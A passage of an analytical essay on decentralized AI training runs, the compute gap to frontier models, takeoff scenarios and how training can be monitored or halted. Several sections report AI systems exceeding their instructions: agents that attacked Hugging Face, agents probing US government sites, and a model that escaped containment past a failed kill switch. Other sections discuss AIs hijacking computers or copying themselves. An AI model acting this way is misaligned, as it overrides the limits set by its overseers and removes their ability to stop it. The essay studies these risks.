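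The table compares Covenant-72B with other models that Lidin and colleagues tested in the same way. Training computation is calculated as 6 FLOP per parameter per token. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Data center | Data center | Internet | Internet |
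| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Computation, FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% | 24.2% |

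Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with little more than half the computation. But Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipes. The comparison therefore shows that training over the internet can produce a model about as good as a data-center model from three years earlier, but not how much the slow connections reduced the model's quality.

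After the internet run had ended, Lidin and colleagues separately trained the model further as a chatbot. It then scored higher than K2 on following instructions (64.7 percent against 45.5) but lower on school mathematics (63.9 percent against 79.0).

Consilience, another model trained over the internet, performed poorly. The company Nous Research trained it on Psyche, its network for pooling underused hardware. It had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all three tests, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing among four answers. Its training text and compression method both differed from Covenant-72B's, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which difference caused the poor results.

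### Splitting the layers among graphics cards

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer needs enough memory for the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than a terabyte for Covenant-72B. Each peer therefore needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which made it more like a small piece of a data center than a home computer. The run used about 135 of these chips on average across all peers.

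Pluralis Research, a company that develops training methods for home graphics cards, instead divided its model, Pluralis-8B, by layers. It grouped the 32 layers into seven stages, and each contributor held only one. Lightweight programs sent each piece of text through one computer per stage and passed the corrections back along the same route. The programs gave faster computers more work and skipped any that stopped responding.

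The model uses 5,120 numbers to represent each token passed between stages. A sequence of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. A typical contributor's computer needed only about 0.28 seconds to process its layers, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

Pluralis reduced the 5,120 numbers to about 51. A comparison from geometry helps explain how. It takes three numbers to describe a point in a room, but only two if the point is known to lie on a tabletop. Pluralis similarly forces everything that the layers add to a token's numbers to lie in a shared space with only about 51 dimensions. Avraham and colleagues do this by writing each layer's output matrix W as

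W = ZUᵀ

U describes the shared space and is the same for every layer, while training adjusts Z. The sender first subtracts the part of the numbers that both computers already know, such as the token's fixed starting values. It then sends the remainder's position in the shared space, from which the receiver can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly. A sequence now takes about 0.03 seconds to send.

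This compression loses nothing in transit, but it restricts what the layers can learn. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. In tests with a model of about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that the restriction did not harm training.

Several computers hold copies of the same stage, and these copies would drift apart if they never exchanged results. Every 20 training steps, they average 5 percent of their parameters, choosing a different 5 percent each time. At about 50 seconds per step, a full cycle through all the parameters takes five and a half hours. The computers keep training during the exchange, so simply overwriting a parameter with the average would erase whatever they had learned in the meantime. They instead calculate

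new value = current value + (average − value sent)

If a computer sent 0.50, has since moved to 0.53 and receives an average of 0.48, its new value is 0.51. It moves toward the others but keeps its own recent progress.

### The Pluralis-8B run

The run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and used 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Contributors supplied 330 nodes, with about 60 connected at a time. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left together around step 40,000, the model's loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

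The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the combined theoretical speed of its graphics cards, it was 63 percent as efficient as a cluster of H100s training a model of similar size. Training took 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP in total, an average of about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is roughly what 22 of Meta's H100s sustained. Meta's full cluster of 16,384 chips could have done the same amount of computation in 80 minutes.

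To measure how unreliable computers affected learning, Avraham and colleagues also trained the model on a dedicated cluster. Its loss there was only slightly lower than in the public run. But the cluster run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm those methods did. The cluster run also stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half as many as the public run.

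Fifty-five percent of the contributors' machines had high-end consumer graphics cards, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. The rest had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card. Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, dozens of times more than most home computers, which suggests that many of them were servers rather than typical home PCs.

Pluralis also provided much of the computing power. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, in part because the last stage needs the most computation. These two stages accounted for 30 percent of the network's theoretical speed. The company also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as its other machines, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total.

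The network stayed small because Pluralis let in at most 60 contributors at a time, not because it lacked volunteers. Of the 612 clients that tried to join, only 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Still, 612 is far fewer than the million devices that joined Folding@home.

### Why phones could not take part

Contributors to Pluralis-8B needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and latency of at most 80 milliseconds. These requirements exclude phones, embedded processors and most home PCs. They are far lower than Covenant-72B's requirement of eight B200s, but both runs tested large machines on slow connections rather than the small devices in Vinge's scenario.

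Dividing the model more finely would not be enough to make training on phones practical. If each phone held a single layer and sustained 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, 30 percent of a typical peak, matching the speed of the Pluralis-8B run would take about 30,000 phones, or more than 900 copies of each layer. Pluralis had about 16 copies of each middle stage. It decided against adding more than 16 to the last stage, although that stage was slowing the others, because the extra copies would have been more likely to diverge.

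A project called CrowdGPT aims to train a model on machines closer to ordinary computers. *Crowd-v1*, the project's 2026 model card, describes a language model with about 658 million parameters, which volunteers are meant to train together. The published parameters are random numbers, so the model is still untrained. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in a day and a half at the speed Meta's chips sustained. Success would therefore be stronger evidence that a project can recruit and coordinate volunteers than that it can reach the frontier.

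### Who controlled the runs

Control stayed central even though the computers had many owners. A single Pluralis service decided which computers could join, checked that they were running unmodified software and assigned each one a stage. Each computer needed a short-lived credential, which Pluralis could refuse to renew if it wanted to expel that computer. Only the company's machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues state that the run was not decentralized, though they hope to eventually remove the central coordinator.

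Pluralis also wants no participant to ever hold the complete model, so that the contributors keep its commercial value. No outside contributor to Pluralis-8B held more than one stage at a time. But Pluralis itself had machines in every stage and stored copies of the parameters in the cloud, so it could assemble the whole model.

Covenant-72B depended less on its developers' own chips, but its peers exchanged messages through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the validator chose whose work to include. A failure of either could have stopped the run. The finished model is much harder to control, because the developers published its parameters under a license that lets anyone use them.

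### How far these runs are from the frontier

The table compares the runs' training compute with 10^26 FLOP, which the largest training runs probably passed in 2025, and with the compute used to train Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | Training computation, FLOP | Factor short of 10^26 | Factor short of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.08 × 10^22 | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 | 8,300 |
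| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 | 1,050 |

To reach 10^26 FLOP in 80 days, Covenant-72B's developers would have needed about 28,000 B200s instead of 135, even if the extra peers did not reduce efficiency.

The gap in speed may be wider than Epoch AI estimated in December 2025, when it put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest data centers. Lidin and colleagues report batch sizes and round times that imply only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower. Epoch AI's figure is higher than the theoretical 16-bit speed of 135 B200s, so it may include other machines or be based on a different counting method.

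Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. Covenant-72B is below this trend, because it used only about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared in December 2024. Growth on trend would have been at least 20-fold over the same period. However, two runs are too few to show that growth has slowed.

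To estimate how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at the largest networks of pooled computers. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The computers that mine Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their 2025 size, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years.

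Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It expects that combining existing methods will make much larger runs possible, though each method reduces quality somewhat and nobody has tested them all together. Epoch AI is more doubtful that decentralized projects can gather enough chips, and it forecasts that they will not reach the frontier this decade.

### The case for decentralized training

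Supporters of decentralized training believe it could eventually outgrow any single company. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, wrote that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Long, who works at Pluralis, argued that a network that attracted people to AI training as Bitcoin attracts them to mining could build the largest and therefore best models. Long expected the higher training cost to matter little, because users would choose the best model.

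Epoch AI draws a much less optimistic conclusion from Bitcoin because it measures the network in dollars rather than watts. By its figures, mining equipment costs about $2 million per megawatt, whereas an AI data center costs about $38 million. Mining chips also cannot train AI models, so a training network would need new ones. If it attracted as much investment as Bitcoin mining has, it could afford less than one gigawatt of AI hardware, and SpaceXAI has spent more than that sum on Colossus 2 alone. Dollars seem the better measure because a training network would have to persuade people to buy chips.

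Long also argued that decentralized training could save money. It could use cheap power from small sources, such as landfill gas, and would not need the cooling that Long put at about 40 percent of a data center's operating costs. That share seems too high for current sites. Epoch AI assumes that a data center uses 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, which means cooling and power losses take 17 to 29 percent of the electricity, and electricity is only part of the operating cost. A more persuasive point is that people have already bought millions of graphics cards for other purposes. These cards can be useful to a network even if they spend much of their time waiting for data.

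The advocates' best technical argument is that slow connections matter less as models grow. When developers split a model by layers into stages on different computers, doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the data passing between stages but quadruples the computation within them. Each computer then has twice as long to send each byte. Avraham and colleagues calculate that their method should therefore become more efficient with larger models, provided that the number of layers per stage and the speed of the computers stay the same. They have tested the method only on models of up to 8.6 billion parameters. Larger stages also take longer for new participants to download, and splitting the model into more stages makes every sequence pass through more computers.

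People also support decentralized training for political reasons. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes its Psyche network as a censorship-resistant response to the concentration of AI development in large corporations. Long wanted a publicly owned competitor to the few companies that dominate AI. A network could counter this dominance without producing a frontier model, since a model that anyone can download limits what companies can charge or forbid. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to produce useful open-weight models that are some way behind the best.

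Reinforcement learning may suit scattered computers better than ordinary training does, because the model's attempts at problems are independent of one another, like Folding@home's simulations. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, which took four times as much computation as adjusting the model. The project started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already done the part of training that requires the most communication.

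Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* presents a similar system designed for home Macs. The Macs generate attempts and send them to a central cluster, which trains the model and sends back updated parameters. The Macs never communicate with one another. The system makes good use of home computers, but it still needs the cluster, and whoever runs the cluster controls the model.

### The same methods in large companies

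Large companies can also use methods that reduce communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same kind of link.

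The new version of DiLoCo also lets groups of chips keep training when another group fails. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for conventional training. In separate tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with conventional training.

If this works for much larger models, a company may not need a network like the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, whose 23 sites exchange data at 6 petabits per second. Google could instead train a model on idle chips at several of its sites, including chips of different generations. Decentralized networks would gain from the same advances, but they still have to recruit their computing power, while Google already owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

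## What concentration means for an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, or takeoff, AI speeds up its own improvement and capability rises very fast. If this happens with the AI systems of 2026 as the starting point, it will begin in data centers that a few companies control, not among Vinge's embedded processors. How much this matters depends partly on whether one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world, which is an older dispute.

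### Four views of takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that one project could gain an overwhelming lead. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Progress accelerates if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies away if it leads to less than one. The whole loop could run inside a single system, so its owner might gain that lead before anyone else caught up.

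Yudkowsky's scenario did not require a large data center. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, that then took over poorly defended computers across the internet. Hijacked home computers could run small models or independent experiments, but the Llama 3 405B case shows that their connections are too slow to train one large model by ordinary methods. An AI that broke into a data center would not have this problem.

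Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson also expected very fast growth. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), published in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Vinge's essay on Digital Gaia, pointed out that farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster. It suggested that machine intelligence could cut the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to weeks. But he expected this growth to spread across the economy. In his view, most progress comes from many small innovations, and projects that trade and copy one another's work will outpace one that develops everything alone.

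In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included networks and organizations among the possible paths to greater-than-human intelligence. He discussed Vinge's 1993 suggestion that a large computer network might become superintelligent, and the objection that something as hard to engineer as intelligence would not arise by accident. He found another version more plausible, in which many people improve the internet's software over many years until adding the last missing component sets off rapid growth in its intelligence.

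Bostrom also defined a collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. It would do best on problems that split into parts. He described the speed of a takeoff as

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought that the faster the takeoff, the more likely a single project would end up in control.

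K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, doubted that a takeoff needed a self-improving agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected AI to automate the tasks of AI research one after another, which would speed up development without any one system rewriting itself. The result would be many specialized services, including some that develop new services.

### Where the hardware is and who controls it

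These writers often discuss the location of AI and the control of AI together, but either can be concentrated without the other.

| | One party in control | Many parties in control |
|---|---|---|
| A few large sites | SpaceXAI trains one model on all of Colossus 2 | Several companies rent parts of the same site |
| Many scattered machines | An AI takes over a million home computers | People run open-weight models on their own PCs |

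Digital Gaia is mainly a claim about hardware, so the concentration of AI capability in large data centers counts against it. That concentration does not show that Yudkowsky was right, because he and Hanson disagreed mainly about control, and Hanson's trading firms and Drexler's services could all run in the same few buildings.

At the end of 2025 no developer was far ahead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154.0, 152.0 and 149.9, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, and the best open-weight model scored about 145. This looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But the index covers only models that outsiders could test, and companies have stronger ones in-house. A close race could also end quickly if AI starts to speed up AI research, because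 the leader's better AI would help it extend its lead.

### Does research need large clusters?

AI research consists largely of trying out ideas. Researchers or AI agents write the code for a new method and run it on chips to see whether it works. If these experiments need large clusters, the use of AI to improve AI will have to begin in the data centers that have them.

AI already does much of the labor of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. On a standard test that asks a model to speed up the code for training a small AI, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster.

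Experiments can limit such gains. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

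The evidence for this is hard to judge from outside. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether compute is one.

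A rival explanation is reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

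Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but gives AI less of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more computation for experiments. Allowing for this cuts the share due to AI from 80 percent to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

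In this formula more labor always helps, but less and less. Other formulas are much stricter. If labor and compute are poor substitutes, progress might follow

progress = 1 ÷ (0.55/labor + 0.45/compute)

with both inputs measured relative to their present levels. The table shows what happens under each formula if AI multiplies research labor while the company's research compute stays fixed. The second formula is only an illustration.

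| Research labor | Progress, Greenblatt's formula | Progress, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 2.2 times |

Company data do not yet show whether many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute were substitutes, so additional AI researchers could make up for the shortage. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which means a realistic experiment needs more compute every year, labor and compute were complements.

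So the main question is whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Sometimes they do, as when Meta chose the size of Llama 3 405B by extrapolating from models with at most 16 billion parameters. But in another case, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 percent of the possible improvement for about $18,000 of computation, but Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

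If small experiments were enough for self-improvement, scattered machines could share the work, because the experiments are independent of one another, like Folding@home's simulations. An experiment of 10^20 FLOP would take one H100 about three days at the speed Meta's chips sustained. It would take a gaming PC that sustained 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s about 23 days, which is slow but possible, and a phone at 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s more than ten years. The argument that self-improvement has to begin in data centers is therefore strong when the alternative is phones and sensors, but weaker when it is a large pool of gaming PCs. In practice, the companies with the best AI researchers, human or artificial, also have the chips, so they have little reason to run their experiments elsewhere.

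### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that its models had taken less computation to train than outsiders had thought. Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Anthropic also stated then that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the FLOP figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

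The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the computation behind frontier models, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He calculates that if newer methods are three times as efficient, matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

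The disclosure weakens the argument that only the owner of an enormous data center can afford to train a leading model. At the speed Meta's chips sustained, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, less than 3 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Many companies and governments could pay for that, but they would still need chips with fast links between them. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used less than a hundredth of the computation of a 10^26 FLOP run.

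It affects the argument from research compute much less. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A $140 million training run would be 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest must go to serving customers, so the total does not show how much Anthropic spends on experiments. Anthropic could make this clear by publishing the split, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for AI companies to report.

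Cheap training runs may result from expensive research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and said that compute is still an important basis for AI research. A company has to test many methods to find the few that make the final run cheap. A competitor that learned the successful methods could skip those tests, so secrecy about algorithms may now protect a leader's position more than the cost of training does.

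### Software can improve faster than hardware spreads

A takeoff driven by software could be over before most people had bought a new phone. New algorithms can make the same chips do more within days, whereas a data center takes many months to build. Replacing the world's roughly five billion smartphones would take even longer, more than five years at the 953 million that IDC expects manufacturers to ship in 2027.

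Whether software alone could drive one depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes models in which the answer turns on one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, doubling the total research effort doubles software efficiency twice. Suppose AI does all the research and its output rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

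| Months needed for | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third doubling | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fourth doubling | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |

If the value is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the formula stops it, such as a limit on software efficiency. But if the value is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

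Fixed research compute makes an intelligence explosion harder, because extra AI researchers would be competing for the same chips. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor, r would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, and an r of 2 would produce only a slight acceleration. But better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on those chips, which would lower the threshold.

Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs, so past growth in computation may have made these algorithms look better than they would in a takeoff with a fixed number of chips. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old ones might have needed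 only 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, and the new ones would have seemed 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this. The existence of such algorithms matters more to where AI is located than the size of the correction does, because a researcher with only small machines could not tell that the algorithms were worth having.

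Fast software progress could also help devices, since a phone can download a better model overnight. But that model would have to fit in the phone's existing memory, and a data center could apply the same advance to a much larger model.

### Seeing a takeoff and stopping it

Large data centers are visible from satellites, so outsiders can see where a takeoff might begin, but not whether one has begun, because the same building can serve chatbots one day and train a new model the next. Anthropic observes that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. Still, concentration leaves fewer places to look. METR could learn a good deal about the acceleration of AI research by studying one company and interviewing about 15 of its employees.

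Concentration also means that someone can order training to stop. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it slowed the growth of its models, partly by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September it halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

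OpenAI has since built faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company trains its frontier models without an internet connection and can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The existing kill switch had failed in September, when an internal model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

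These pauses were voluntary. They show that an operator can stop a large training system when it wants to, but an operator in a close race may not want to. Each pause also covered only one company, so competitors could keep running their own systems.

Nobody could issue a comparable order to a network of phones, cars and appliances from hundreds of manufacturers, though some parts would be easier to stop than others. Apple and Google can update the operating systems on most smartphones, so a few companies could intervene across billions of phones. Many embedded processors never receive updates, and their owners may not know they exist. The scattered networks that people have built still have central points. Folding@home needed its servers, and Covenant-72B needed its validator and a storage provider.

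Copying a finished model is much easier than training one. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte, which would take about 11 hours to transfer over a 200-megabit-per-second home connection. Running the copy would require a powerful server, but not the cluster that trained it. Shutting down the original data center would then stop further training there but leave the copy working. So the best time to halt a dangerous model is before its developer publishes it, a thief steals it or the model copies itself elsewhere.

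Rules that rely on finding and inspecting large sites would weaken if training dispersed.

### How each capability moves outward

Capabilities that first appear in large data centers reach smaller machines later, as developers find ways to get the same performance from fewer parameters. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. Two years later Google released Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that scored 130.7 and fits on a good gaming PC when compressed to four bits per parameter. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the two models may be about equally capable. But by then the best data-center model, OpenAI's o1, had reached 142.3.

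This delay gives people some warning. If a model in a data center is good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, its developer and others have time to prepare before anyone can run an equally capable model on a home PC. The warning is useful only if somebody tests the first model and reports the result.

A takeoff could widen or narrow the gap between frontier models and the models that consumer hardware can run. If AI progress doubles in speed, a model one year behind the frontier will be as far behind in capability as a two-year-old model used to be. Consumer hardware lags by roughly a year, so its owners would fall further behind in capability even if the delay stayed the same. But AI researchers could also get better at shrinking models. The delay might then fall to only a few months, and a capability might reach millions of PCs before anyone had decided what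 to do about it.

Hanson's view of growth fits this stage well. Even if one company starts a takeoff, the benefits can spread through published methods, open-weight models and cheap services. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that spreading takes time, and that a system far enough ahead might stop it.

### Agent teams and the best defense of Vinge

The strongest point in Vinge's favor is that AI increasingly works as a network of many minds. *When AI builds itself* describes a safety project in which Claude agents working in parallel proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A much larger and more capable team of this kind could meet Bostrom's definition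 of a collective superintelligence.

Vinge's idea of telling minds apart by the bandwidth between them also fits agents. The chips that run a single agent exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while two agents that write to each other at 20 tokens per second exchange about 80 bytes per second. By Vinge's standard, the chips belong to one mind and the agents are separate minds in a network.

That network does not need fast links. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to write one token, which is roughly four bytes of text, so an agent does nearly 20 billion FLOP for every byte it sends to another agent. At the speed Meta's chips sustained, an H100 on a 200-megabit-per-second home connection needs only about 16 million FLOP of work per byte to stay busy. Agents could therefore work together from a million homes, as long as each home had a machine able to run one. In this respect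 Vinge was right that many connected processors can make up a larger intelligence. Training is the exception, because home connections are too slow for it.

Agents stay in data centers because sharing machines is cheaper. One group of 18 DeepSeek servers generates nearly 13,000 answers at once, so a network of that many agents could fit into a few racks. They would all be copies of one model, run by one operator who could switch them all off together.

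It is also uncertain how much the number of agents contributes. Anthropic compared its team of agents with people rather than with a single agent given the same 800 hours, so the result does not separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of more work. Bostrom's condition also applies. A thousand agents can search a large program for errors in parallel, but they help much less with a proof in which each step depends on the previous one.

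Another defense of Digital Gaia is that it could come at a later stage. AI in data centers might design models efficient enough to run on a sensor or a household appliance, as well as the chips they would need. Anthropic expects that robotics might quickly follow once AI can improve itself, and robots would supply the effectors in Vinge's description. Vinge expected his paths to interact, so his account allows for one path helping to bring about another.

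This version is plausible but weaker than Vinge's 2010 claim that the network of devices was a path to the Singularity. If superhuman AI in data centers has to come first and design the devices, the network is a product of that AI. To count as a path, the devices would have to add something the data centers lacked, most likely by learning from the physical world and sharing what they learned with one another without a central training run.
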